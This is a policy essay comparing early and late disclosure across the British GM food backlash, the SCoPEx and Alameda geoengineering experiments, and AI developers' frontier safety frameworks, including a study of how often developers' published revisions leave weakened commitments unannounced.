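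In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that genetically modified potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. According to *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006), his institute suspended him, barred him from speaking to the press for almost four months and eventually forced him to retire. Other scientists rejected his findings, though The Lancet, a leading medical journal, published some of them the following year.

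The frozen-food chain Iceland had already said in 1998 that it would take modified ingredients out of its own-brand products. In 1999 the bigger supermarkets followed, and the purée disappeared. That June several EU governments said they would block new approvals until there were rules for tracing and labelling modified products. The EU approved no new modified crop between late 1998 and 2004. In 2003 it passed two laws requiring companies to trace modified ingredients through the supply chain and to label food made from them, even when no modified DNA remained in it.

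James and Marks measured trust in Britain as the share of people who had confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology. That share was 40.2% in 1996, 34.4% in 1999 and 50.3% in 2002. Press coverage of biotechnology, and its negative tone, peaked in 1999.

The recovery surprised James and Marks, since Slovic's principle implies that trust should return slowly. It persisted even after British officials admitted in May 2000 that farmers had unknowingly planted unapproved modified oilseed rape on more than 22,000 acres the year before. James and Marks thought that people's existing attitudes and knowledge of science best explained the rebound. In *Climate change for biotechnology?*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2003) similarly found that opposition to modified food and crops fell in the British surveys after 1999, and argued that the public was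 still open to persuasion.

The British controversy over genetically modified food is the best evidence in favour of waiting, because attention fell and trust rose within about three years of the peak. But by then shops had removed most of the products people objected to, and the EU had stopped approving new crops. Opponents may have calmed down because they had largely won. A company that waits usually hopes to keep its product on the market, so it may not see the same decline in opposition.

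Trust and acceptance also diverged. In February 2003 the Financial Times reported that research for the government's biotechnology watchdog had found that people trusted neither the government nor the industry over modified crops but were not fundamentally opposed to them (Mason 2003). The survey that James and Marks used had found confidence returning a year earlier, though it also covered universities, which may partly explain the result.

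In 2010, a European Commission survey across the EU concluded that the general crisis of confidence of the 1990s had passed, and found that 53% of people were optimistic about biotechnology. Yet opponents of genetically modified food outnumbered supporters by three to one, and no country had a majority in favour. Support had fluctuated since 1996 but fallen overall. Britain and Denmark did not follow this trend, and support there was relatively high.

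Support tended to be highest in countries that grew modified crops, and was lowest in older EU members that had banned them. The bans may have sustained opposition, or governments may have been following their voters. After fourteen years, most of Europe still had not accepted modified food.

### Did late labelling cause the backlash?

The British story is partly a lesson about disclosure. Shoppers bought the purée when the label was honest, then rebelled when companies put modified soya in their food without telling them. Poortinga and Pidgeon's British participants named labelling among the most important conditions for trusting the regulation of modified crops, along with public consultation, company liability for damage and a test that could detect modified produce.

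But the purée and the soya differed in more than their labels. The purée was a single product that cost shoppers less, while the soya was an imported ingredient that was hard to avoid and offered shoppers no obvious benefit. Honest labelling also failed to save the purée in 1999. By then EU law already required labels on many foods containing modified soya, and the strictest rules, which came later, did not restore European support. Vermont's labels coincided with a fall in opposition, but that fall had disappeared by the following March.

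The American experience also suggests that missing labels were not enough to cause a revolt. American companies sold modified soya and maize without labels in the United States from the mid-1990s, and for years they met far less resistance there than in Europe.

The main rival explanation is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow" disease. Scientists identified it in British cattle in November 1986. For years the government and the beef industry assured people that beef was safe, even after the disease turned up in cats in 1990. On 20 March 1996, weeks after the purée went on sale, the health secretary announced that BSE might be the source of a new fatal brain disease, which had already infected ten young people. Sales of British beef fell by 40%. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but James and Marks cite other researchers' view that the announcement destroyed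 what was left of the government's credibility on food.

BSE can't be the whole cause either. The purée sold well for more than two years after the announcement, and trust in the people running biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, when BSE was already well known. Nobody can quantify how much the labels contributed, but the most plausible explanation is a combination of causes. BSE made people doubt official assurances about food, they could not avoid the soya, and Pusztai and the press gave them a reason for alarm.

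In the BSE affair, officials spoke too confidently and corrected themselves late. This resembles the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, in which trust fell most when an official had been certain and wrong. For a developer, an unjustified assurance about safety is probably more dangerous than a missing label.

### AI in 2025 and 2026

A developer waiting for the argument over AI to cool will find little sign of that in the Pew Research Center's polling. Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was 50% in 2025.

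Several polls from 2026 were about policy instead, so they can't extend the series, but none suggests that the public is calm. In Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, an online poll of 1,000 American adults on 18 August 2026, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model. The wording probably raised support, since few people oppose careful evaluation, and the sample was not random. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites other polls in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation, 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down.

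The Just Capital poll also suggests that getting used to the technology may not stop people from worrying about it. People who used AI every day were more likely to want a slowdown than respondents overall, 78% against 72%. They were also much more likely to expect a slowdown to increase their trust in AI models, 72% against 55%. As in the Quebec survey on medical records, people were predicting their own reactions. Still, daily users have plainly accepted the technology, and they want more checks on it.

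The public may not yet be firmly divided, at least on oversight. Austin notes that the 86% who backed independent standards came from across the political spectrum. If so, a developer that explains its safety governance now would be addressing a public that mostly agrees on wanting oversight, and it can't be sure that agreement will last another three years.

A developer that still prefers to wait needs to estimate how long. If opinion on AI followed British opinion on modified food, the wait would be about three years from the peak, and nobody knows whether AI has reached its peak. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, announcing at the start became the better choice once the chance of exposure passed 25%. If the chance of exposure is 3% each month, a secret has about a one in three chance of lasting three years. Even at 1% a month, the chance of exposure over three years is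 about 30%, so the company would do better to announce at the start. A company that is very good at keeping secrets could wait longer, but it might then find, as sellers of modified food did in much of Europe, that press coverage has faded and most people still don't want the product.

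## Solar geoengineering experiments, announced and concealed

Solar geoengineering has met organised opposition before anyone has used it, whereas people objected to genetically modified food once shops were selling it. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting slightly more sunlight back into space, for instance by releasing fine particles high in the atmosphere or spraying sea salt into clouds over the ocean to brighten them. It would not remove the greenhouse gases that cause the warming, and critics fear it would disrupt rainfall, distract governments from cutting emissions and cause rapid warming if it stopped suddenly.

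Most solar geoengineering research happens on computers. The few scientists who wanted to experiment outdoors had to decide how much to tell people beforehand, and two American teams made opposite choices. Harvard announced its experiment years ahead, while a group led by the University of Washington told almost nobody in the city where it worked. Both experiments were small and posed very little physical risk, but neither was completed.

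### SCoPEx, announced years ahead

Harvard researchers first proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in 2014, according to *Outdoor SRM Experiments* by SRM360, a non-profit group that tracks solar geoengineering research. A balloon would carry instruments to about 20 kilometres, release a few pounds of mineral dust and steer back through the plume to see how the dust behaved. Gelles (2024), a New York Times profile of the project's co-leader David Keith, reports that the team considered a test in 2018, possibly over Arizona, but could not find a partner to launch the balloon. When the plan became public, a group of Indigenous people issued a manifesto against geoengineering.

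In 2019 Harvard convened an independent committee to advise on a solar geoengineering experiment. The committee set out to review the experiment's finances, science and legal position, and to have the public consulted. It wanted the consultation to cover where the technology might lead, but the researchers thought this was too vague and restrictive. The two sides agreed as a compromise that it would cover local concerns and the rules for research. Committee members later described their work in Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024), *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*

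The team then chose Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for a 2021 flight that would only test the equipment and release nothing. In February that year, environmental groups wrote to Swedish ministries to object. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, wrote to the committee that nobody had sought an agreement with the Saami, and that a small test could not be separated from the project's larger purpose. It called solar geoengineering "the direct opposite of the respect" that Indigenous peoples learn to show nature. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight with the committee's agreement (Fountain and Flavelle, 2021), and the committee asked for a proper public consultation in Sweden before any flight. That consultation never happened, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that it had cancelled the project.

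SCoPEx was open with other scientists and with anyone who followed the subject, but much less so with the people around the launch site. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the project's advisory committee for a time, complains in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that Harvard set up the committee several years after the project began, too late to influence the early decisions. Some outsiders saw it as an afterthought, and others accused Harvard of creating it to justify the experiment.

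### Alameda, where the city read about it in the newspaper

The University of Washington's Marine Cloud Brightening Program wanted to check whether a machine resembling a snow maker could produce the right kind of salt particles. Its partners included SilverLining, a group that campaigns for research in this field. They put the sprayer on the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier, now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay, and expected to test it for months.

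The experiment launched publicly on 2 April 2024. Alameda's mayor, Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft, learned of it from the New York Times. In early May the city ordered a halt because the work breached the museum's lease, and said in *City responds to questions* (City of Alameda, 2024) that it saw no sign of a threat to health or the environment. The experts it hired found "little to no risk" to people or wildlife, and no possible effect on the local climate.

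City staff had drawn up conditions for letting the work resume, such as air monitors and limited hours. The council rejected them and, shortly after midnight on 5 June, voted unanimously to end the experiment, according to Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*. Councillor Malia Vella objected to considering the request at all, because "we're rewarding the fact that there was no disclosure". Sarah Doherty, the programme's director, told the council that her team thought it had met the regional permit rules and that the museum's arrangement with the city covered the work. She also revealed that the team had already sprayed on 26, 27 and 28 March, before the launch.

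### What the records added a year later

In July 2025 the reporter Corbin Hiar published *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show*, based on more than 400 internal documents that his news service had obtained from the university through a public records request. Hiar (2025) quotes a text message sent in August 2023, before a meeting with museum officials. The sender wanted help with an air quality review before raising the subject, but added, "I'd avoid scaring them overly". That November a public relations adviser to SilverLining emailed the team about a visit from a National Public Radio reporter: "There will be no mention of the study taking place in Alameda".

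NPR later told Hiar's news service that the researchers did discuss Alameda with the reporter, who covered the experiment five months later. The instruction therefore shows what the adviser wanted, but the team seems not to have followed it fully. The team also kept the museum deck open to visitors, which suggests it did not want total secrecy.

By December 2023, according to a draft report to donors, the team had shared its science plan with colleagues at two federal agencies, but it left relations with Alameda's leaders to the museum staff. The council's complaint was therefore partly that donors and federal scientists had heard about the experiment while the elected officials of the place where it happened had not.

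The records also described a much larger test. In a 2023 research plan, submitted to a charitable foundation with a request for money, the team proposed brightening clouds over 3,900 square miles of ocean, an area larger than Puerto Rico. The team was considering sites off the west coasts of North America, Chile and south-central Africa. The test would go ahead only if the Alameda test succeeded, and the two together would cost $10 million to $20 million.

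Doherty admitted in SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda* that her team had been too cautious and had "waited too long" to tell the public. She denied that the team was working towards the larger test, which she called a theoretical description drawn from published papers. Published work partly supports her, since *Taking it outside*, a 2022 study of climate experiments by Low, Baum and Sovacool, already describes the programme as a project with a three-stage plan. But a proposal with a budget and a list of possible sites, sent to a funder, looks like more than theory. The foundation told Hiar's news service that it had given the university $5 million and SilverLining nearly $11.9 million for research on solar geoengineering.

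At the council meeting in 2024, Ashcraft said she wanted to understand both the small experiment and where the technology was "leading to". An honest answer would have included the larger proposal, which nobody in Alameda could reasonably have been expected to find in the scientific literature.

### Different objections, the same result

| | SCoPEx | Alameda |
|---|---|---|
| When outsiders learned of it | Years before any flight | Around the launch; the city learned from the press |
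| Main objectors | The Saami Council, Swedish and international environmental groups | The city council and most of the public speakers |
| Main grounds | Solar geoengineering itself, and no agreement with the Saami | No notice to the city, the lease, and too little clear information |
| Who stopped it | The Swedish Space Corporation, with the committee's agreement | The council, unanimously |
| What the team released | Nothing | Salt spray, for about 20 minutes in all |

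The team in Alameda could have met many of the council's objections by asking first. The council might still have refused, because most public speakers opposed the experiment and some opposed geoengineering altogether. In Sweden, earlier talks might have answered the complaint about consent, but probably no timetable would have satisfied people who thought the whole idea was wrong.

Nobody surveyed trust in either team, but in Alameda the damage is visible in what officials said. Ashcraft thought the researchers' information was insufficient and at times contradictory. The records then drew criticism from within the field. Sikina Jinnah, who had served on the SCoPEx committee, called the lack of local engagement "a serious misstep". Daniele Visioni, a Cornell atmospheric scientist, defended the science and thought even the larger test unlikely to alter the weather, but he distinguished what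 the team had to disclose from what it would have been smart to disclose.

The damage at Harvard was mostly internal. Gelles describes the team and its committee blaming each other for the collapse. The cancellation did not end Keith's career in the field. He moved to the University of Chicago, which is letting him hire ten faculty members for a new geoengineering programme. That is some evidence of how universities regard him, but not of how the Saami do.

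### The state bans

Three American states have banned geoengineering since then. OpenSkies, a campaign website that tracks the bills, dates the bans to April 2024 in Tennessee, June 2025 in Florida and August 2025 in Louisiana. None of the accounts of the laws links the bans to Alameda.

Tennessee enacted its ban in the same month as the Alameda launch, so the experiment can hardly have inspired it. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) counts 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, the year before Alameda's city government learned of the sprayer. It traces much of the support to the "chemtrails" theory, the false belief that aircraft trails contain secretly sprayed chemicals, and also mentions distrust of government and worries about property and state sovereignty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*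 likewise blames misinformation for the bans, and treats Alameda separately, as a case of poor communication.

All of these writers want the research to continue, and blaming conspiracy theorists suits them. A secretive experiment may also have made the conspiracy theory sound more plausible to a few legislators, though nobody has produced evidence of that.

A case from Alaska is closer to what one would expect. In the summer of 2026 the company Rainmaker surprised residents and local officials by testing cloud seeding, an old technique for producing rain, near the town of Homer. On 20 October the Kenai Peninsula Borough, which includes Homer, passed a law requiring anyone who wants to modify the weather to disclose the plan and obtain permission or pay a fine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026). Segall also wrote that account, and the law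 resembles the permits he had been recommending. Still, the borough responded to an undisclosed test by requiring disclosure, without banning weather modification.

### Twenty-one experiments compared

Low and colleagues looked for patterns across a larger group, screening 44 experiments planned or completed since 1990. They studied 21 closely: ten that spread crushed rock to absorb carbon dioxide, four that fertilised the ocean so that plankton would absorb it, three on brightening clouds, three on releasing particles in the stratosphere and one on protecting ice.

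Low and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of factors that go with an outcome, in this case opposition. Stricter versions of the method score every factor in every case and derive the combinations by formal logic. Low and colleagues instead wrote case histories covering how the planners designed and oversaw each experiment, how opposition arose, how the planners responded and what the episode meant for later projects. They then drew out common themes.

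Five of the 21 experiments were marked as clearly controversial. Opposition was most visible where critics could tie a test to engineering the whole planet and where a network of environmental groups, led in recent years by the ETC Group, decided to campaign. These groups argue against each experiment in much the same way, saying that the test is a slippery slope, that it may cause local harm, that nobody consented, and that it breaks a United Nations moratorium, which is in fact a voluntary decision from 2010. They then pressure the host government. Projects that promised local benefits, such as better soil for farmers, or that were presented as basic science met much less opposition.

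A small physical risk did not protect a project, and careful oversight did not reliably do so either. SPICE, a British plan to spray water from a balloon one kilometre up, had an outside panel, an environmental assessment and meetings with interested groups. Its leaders still cancelled it in 2012 after a campaign against it, though the reason they gave was a conflict of interest over a patent.

Low and colleagues did not examine the date of disclosure as a separate factor. They also chose many of their 21 cases because those cases had been controversial, so the sample is no basis for estimating how often openness leads to opposition.

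### Projects that involved local people

In 2020 a team from Southern Cross University in Australia sprayed sea salt over the Great Barrier Reef, using technology like the sprayer that Alameda rejected. The team hopes to cool the water during heatwaves to protect the coral. It complied with national environmental law and obtained the consent of the area's Indigenous custodians. The ETC Group and its allies were slow to object, and the work has continued. Symes (2026) reports in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is now funding more of the reef work, along with a Cambridge-led project in Arctic Canada that pumps seawater onto sea ice to thicken it.

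Shaun Fitzgerald, who directs a climate research centre at Cambridge, told SRM360 that local and Indigenous people take an active part in both projects and are not just consulted. Cambridge leads the ice project, so he is hardly neutral, but the permission in Australia is documented.

The reef project probably benefited from involving local people, but it also had advantages that consultation could not have given SCoPEx. People who live near the reef stand to gain if it survives, and the team described the spraying as local adaptation and avoided the word "geoengineering". Low and colleagues report complaints from other scientists that the Australians had escaped scrutiny by describing it this way. A project can therefore be open with local people and still choose a description that helps it avoid criticism from elsewhere.

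Local consent isn't always enough either. In 2012 a company founded by a Haida village on Canada's Pacific coast added iron to the ocean, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. The villagers had voted for the loan that paid for it. Campaigners then told the press that the project breached international guidelines, other Haida authorities said it had taken them by surprise, and the company dissolved.

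### Does openness give opponents time to organise?

There is a good case that announcing an experiment early helps opponents stop it. ETC Group (2024) dates its opposition to SCoPEx to 2015, six years before the planned flight in Sweden, and calls the cancellation a victory for civil society and Indigenous organisations. "If we do this again, we won't be open in the same way," David Keith, one of the project's lead scientists, told Gelles. At a think tank event that Hiar covered, Keith also argued that scientists would never study a controversial subject if they needed broad agreement first.

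The older experiments give him some support.

| Experiment | What its planners made known | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russian particle release, 2008 | Published the results in 2009 | Completed, with no visible campaign |
| Lohafex, ocean fertilisation, 2009 | A prominent German and Indian project | Completed, after Germany paused it for independent reviews |
| E-PEACE, cloud study off California, 2011 | Described as atmospheric science | Completed; criticism came later |
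| SPICE, 2012 | Plans under review by an outside panel | Cancelled |
| SCoPEx, 2014 to 2024 | Plans public for years | Cancelled |

The two projects that attracted the least attention finished without trouble. Lohafex, the main exception, shows that an open project can survive a campaign against it if a government is willing to ask for independent reviews and act on them. Opponents had targeted Germany's international reputation, and the ministries could use the reviews to answer them.

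Keith's remark alarmed Bedsworth, who supports research like SCoPEx and fears that the two cancellations will teach scientists to hide their work. Some of the field's newer funding has gone to Stardust Solutions, whose work is already hard for outsiders to see. The company announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million for outdoor experiments, but it is unclear whether it has run any, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. A company developing patents also has commercial reasons for secrecy, so Stardust's secrecy may have little to do with SCoPEx.

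But Alameda suggests that secrecy now delays opposition only briefly. The city stopped the spraying about a month after the launch, and by June the Center for International Environmental Law had sent its climate director to speak at the council meeting. When campaigners already have their arguments ready, late notice helps only an experiment that can finish before they hear about it, as E-PEACE could. The Alameda test could not, because it was meant to run for months on the deck of a public museum.

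Secrecy also works better for a single test than for a programme that needs further permission and public money. Before Alameda, Doherty's team had hoped to borrow federal ships and planes. Nine days after the vote, she wrote to colleagues that federal aircraft weren't "going to happen any time soon". The change of president would probably have ended that hope anyway. An AI developer resembles the programme, since it releases one model after another while the same regulators, journalists and customers watch.

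The comparison also fails because an AI developer has less to fear from openness. A geoengineering team needs permission to use someone's airspace, coast or aircraft carrier, so its opponents know whom to lobby. A developer that publishes the powers of its safety board usually needs no host's permission to keep the board or release a model. Opponents can embarrass the developer, as they embarrassed Google over ATEAC, but early notice doesn't let them block its plans.

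People can disagree about whether a veto is a bad outcome. Keith lost an experiment that he thought could help save lives. But early notice is supposed to give people the chance to refuse a project, and the Saami Council heard about this one in time to do so.

### How much a few cases can settle

SCoPEx was announced early and the Alameda experiment late, and both failed, so timing alone did not decide the result. Early publicity could still have brought SCoPEx a campaign it would otherwise have escaped, and late notice could have turned the Alameda council against an experiment when it would otherwise have agreed to a few air monitors. The experiments also differed in technology, country, objectors and legal position, and any of these could have mattered more than timing.

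Adding more cases is of limited help, because a list of known experiments leaves out any that stayed secret and so may make concealment look less successful than it is. The list is also short. SRM360 had identified only nine outdoor activities by 2025, and it doubted whether some of them counted as experiments.

The cases show that neither openness nor secrecy guarantees that a project will be completed. They can't show how much a project's chances would have changed with earlier notice.

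ARIA's programme may provide better evidence. It has funded three more outdoor experiments, whose teams were still looking for sites in April 2026. Under its rules, each team must talk to local people in person, let them influence the design and publish an independent impact assessment before an oversight committee considers the plan. The teams are informing local people as well as the wider public, which SCoPEx did not do. The process is slow, though, and no British site had been confirmed a year after the funding announcement.

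## What AI developers publish, and what they change without saying so

AI developers now tell the public far more about their safety governance than Google did about DeepMind's ethics board. Anyone can download the rules Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set themselves for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. But the companies often rewrite these rules, and their announcements leave out many of the changes.

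### Frameworks, system cards and the power to stop a release

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted twelve developers with a framework by September 2026. Seven of them published their first versions within the same two weeks in February 2025, around an international AI summit in Paris, so they were probably meeting a shared deadline rather than waiting for public opinion to settle.

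Some large developers have no framework. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index found no framework at the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

Two developers published unfinished rules and labeled them as unfinished, as Google could have done in 2015. OpenAI called its first framework a "beta" and replaced it sixteen months later, listing twelve changes. xAI published its framework as a draft in February 2025 and adopted a final version that August, but never explained what it had changed. Zhu counted 34 important changes.

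Companies publish system cards when they release a model, so the public sees the evidence only after the company has decided to release the model. The evidence is also hard to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies usually run many tests on their main models and publish the results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model that has already seen the questions will look better than it is.

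Developers are less clear about who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. It found no procedure at xAI that ties release decisions to whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic has at least committed to outside audits.

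This vagueness may reduce trust in the companies. In Slovic's nuclear plant data, the good news that raised trust most was that a local board could close the plant. Readers can't credit a company for giving a safety body that kind of power if they can't find out whether it has.

### Three attempts to score the companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the researchers were from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

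These are low marks against a demanding standard, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young industry might be expected to score badly. More tellingly, they calculate that a company matching the best commitment among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest on risk governance, meaning who decides and who checks. The best combined score there was 75% and the median was 20%. Most companies scored zero for having a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Companies can't blame these gaps on unsolved research problems, since banks and airlines settled such questions long ago. But Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promise in their documents, so a company with good practices but a thin document would score badly.

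A Future of Life Institute panel assessed companies' conduct as well as their documents. It gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the other five a D- or an F. The leading companies did better at sharing information than at governance. OpenAI earned a B- for information sharing and a C for governance, and Google DeepMind earned a B- and a C-.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a longer period. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness, and the average went from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then back to 41 in December 2025. Wan and colleagues report how far six well-known companies fell in the last year. Combining those falls with the 2025 scores in AIGazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* gives the following:

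| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

The index itself changed, so the drop in scores does not by itself show a collapse in openness. According to Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, two of which tied for last place. Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, compared with 30% in 2025.

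The loss of cooperation matters because cooperation produced much of the 2024 rise. When the researchers asked for reports that year, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Part of the later fall therefore comes from companies no longer answering, and part from stricter scoring. Some of the fall is a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

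The index is also a poor guide to safety governance. Most of its indicators concern subjects such as training data, computing power and usage, and only a handful cover danger thresholds, outside testing, whistleblowers or a body that reviews models before release. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, but it is not among the twelve developers whose frameworks Zhu collected.

### How to count a silent revision

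All three scorecards grade a company at one moment. Stelling and colleagues noticed that some frameworks had become weaker between versions, and that without a record of the changes outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, turned that observation into a measurement by checking, for every important change to a framework, whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would know about it.

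Developers have given three kinds of account:

- A redline is a marked-up copy of the framework that shows every word added or deleted.
- An itemised changelog lists the changes one by one.
- A narrative post explains the revision in ordinary prose, usually on the company's blog.

Zhu found nineteen revisions. Anthropic published redlines for five, and companies gave itemised changelogs for another six and narrative posts for four. xAI gave no account of its four revisions.

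The collection holds 43 versions, including nine files that companies replaced with altered ones without changing the version label. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to do something, whether it "must" or only "may". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how binding it is (for example, by replacing "will" with "may"), what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result.

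Zhu then sorted the material changes. A change counts as announced if the company's account would tell a reader that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment or its general subject but not what happened to it. It is silent if the account doesn't identify it at all. From these come two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

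lenient rate = silent / all material changes

When Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, it made 27 material changes. It fully announced 14, partly announced 10 and did not announce 3. The share of changes not fully announced was therefore 48% (13 of 27), and the share not announced at all was 11% (3 of 27).

The eight revisions with a changelog or a narrative post contained 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of them, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The rate of unannounced changes is 64% on the strict count, which includes partly announced changes, and 30% on the lenient count, which excludes them.

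| Revision | Account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
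| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI is missing from the table because a company that explains nothing has no account to compare with its text. This flatters the industry. xAI made 88 material changes over its four revisions, and if they counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

### What the companies left out

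Some of the omitted changes are important. OpenAI promised in its beta framework to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. In April 2025, it reduced this promise to a clause on outside evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI, and it did not include the change among the twelve items in its changelog.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024, and the new one compares progress only with "historical rates". Removing the number makes the threshold harder to enforce, though DeepMind described its definitions as "sharpened" in its announcement.

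Microsoft used to review its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence", and Zhu counts the change as partly announced. Meta disclosed a much bigger retreat more clearly. Its old framework ruled out releasing a high-risk model, the new one allows release with safeguards, and the changelog gave both rules in a single line.

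Narrative posts left 70% of material changes unidentified on the strict reading and itemised changelogs left 61%, a gap that could easily be chance. Length didn't help much either. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision, and 58 of the 86 changes still failed the strict test, while DeepMind got its 48% with 358 words.

Zhu found that the rate tended to be lower when a company listed more separate items (rank correlation -0.58). This is weak evidence because it rests on eight revisions, and the correlation nearly disappears (-0.13) once the number of items is divided by the number of changes. Listing every change is still good advice, simply because it lets readers see what changed.

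A redline marks changes mechanically. To test one, Zhu traced Anthropic's next revision, which made five material changes to 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's accompanying prose did not identify two of them on the strict reading. Even with the redline, readers had to work out for themselves whether those two made the rules tougher or weaker. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions (Zhu counts seven, but the study lists eight). It didn't publish one for the February 2026 revision, which was its largest.

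Zhu also found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Counting the 173 new commitments that developers added, those 230 were just under half of all material changes. The second figure is fairer, although a new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one.

The study's most damaging result is that weakenings failed the strict test more often than strengthenings, by 70% to 52%. The gap comes mostly from vague disclosure. Developers mentioned weakenings only vaguely in 37% of cases, against 22% for strengthenings. They left the two out entirely at about the same rate, 33% against 30%, so the lenient reading shows no real difference.

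Zhu suggests that organisations like to describe what they add and say less about what they loosen, without necessarily meaning to hide anything. There were only 54 strengthenings, and the significance test treats changes in one document as independent, though the same few people probably wrote up all of them. The pattern did appear in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those had only two or four strengthenings.

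### How far to trust the figures

Zhu worked alone, using a Claude model for the first round of coding and then checking 244 of the 710 rows individually. Claude models did all the repeat coding, and no other person coded anything independently. Two of the Claude models agreed well with the final codes on whether a change was material. Their agreement on whether the company had announced the change was much lower, below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions.

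The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Most of the disagreement is over whether a vague mention counts as partial disclosure or none, which doesn't affect the strict rate.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies under study. Nothing suggests that the model favored Anthropic, whose February 2026 revision scored slightly worse than average, but a human coder would have been a better check. Fine-grained counting also raises the rate. When Zhu grouped the changes by document section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

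Every revised framework was public, so this was not secrecy of the kind Google practised. Anyone with both versions and a couple of days to compare them could have found the changes. But few people do this, and journalists on a deadline read the announcement instead. Anyone who then audits a company against its current framework will also take the weakened rule as the starting point.

### Six episodes with dates

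The table lists six cases from 2025 and 2026 in order. The bill in the fifth row is only loosely relevant because it concerned how the government should regulate AI developers, but it is the only clear case of exposure.

| What happened | When the company acted | When the public learned, and from whom | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta changed two commitments in its framework and kept the version number | By 28 March 2025 | Meta gave no account; Zhu documented the changes in September 2026 | Meta's next version, in April 2026, had a changelog |
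| OpenAI weakened its promise of access for outside researchers and governments | 15 April 2025 | The new text was public at once, but Zhu identified the omission in September 2026 | The Future of Life Institute still praised OpenAI's outside testing in July 2026 |
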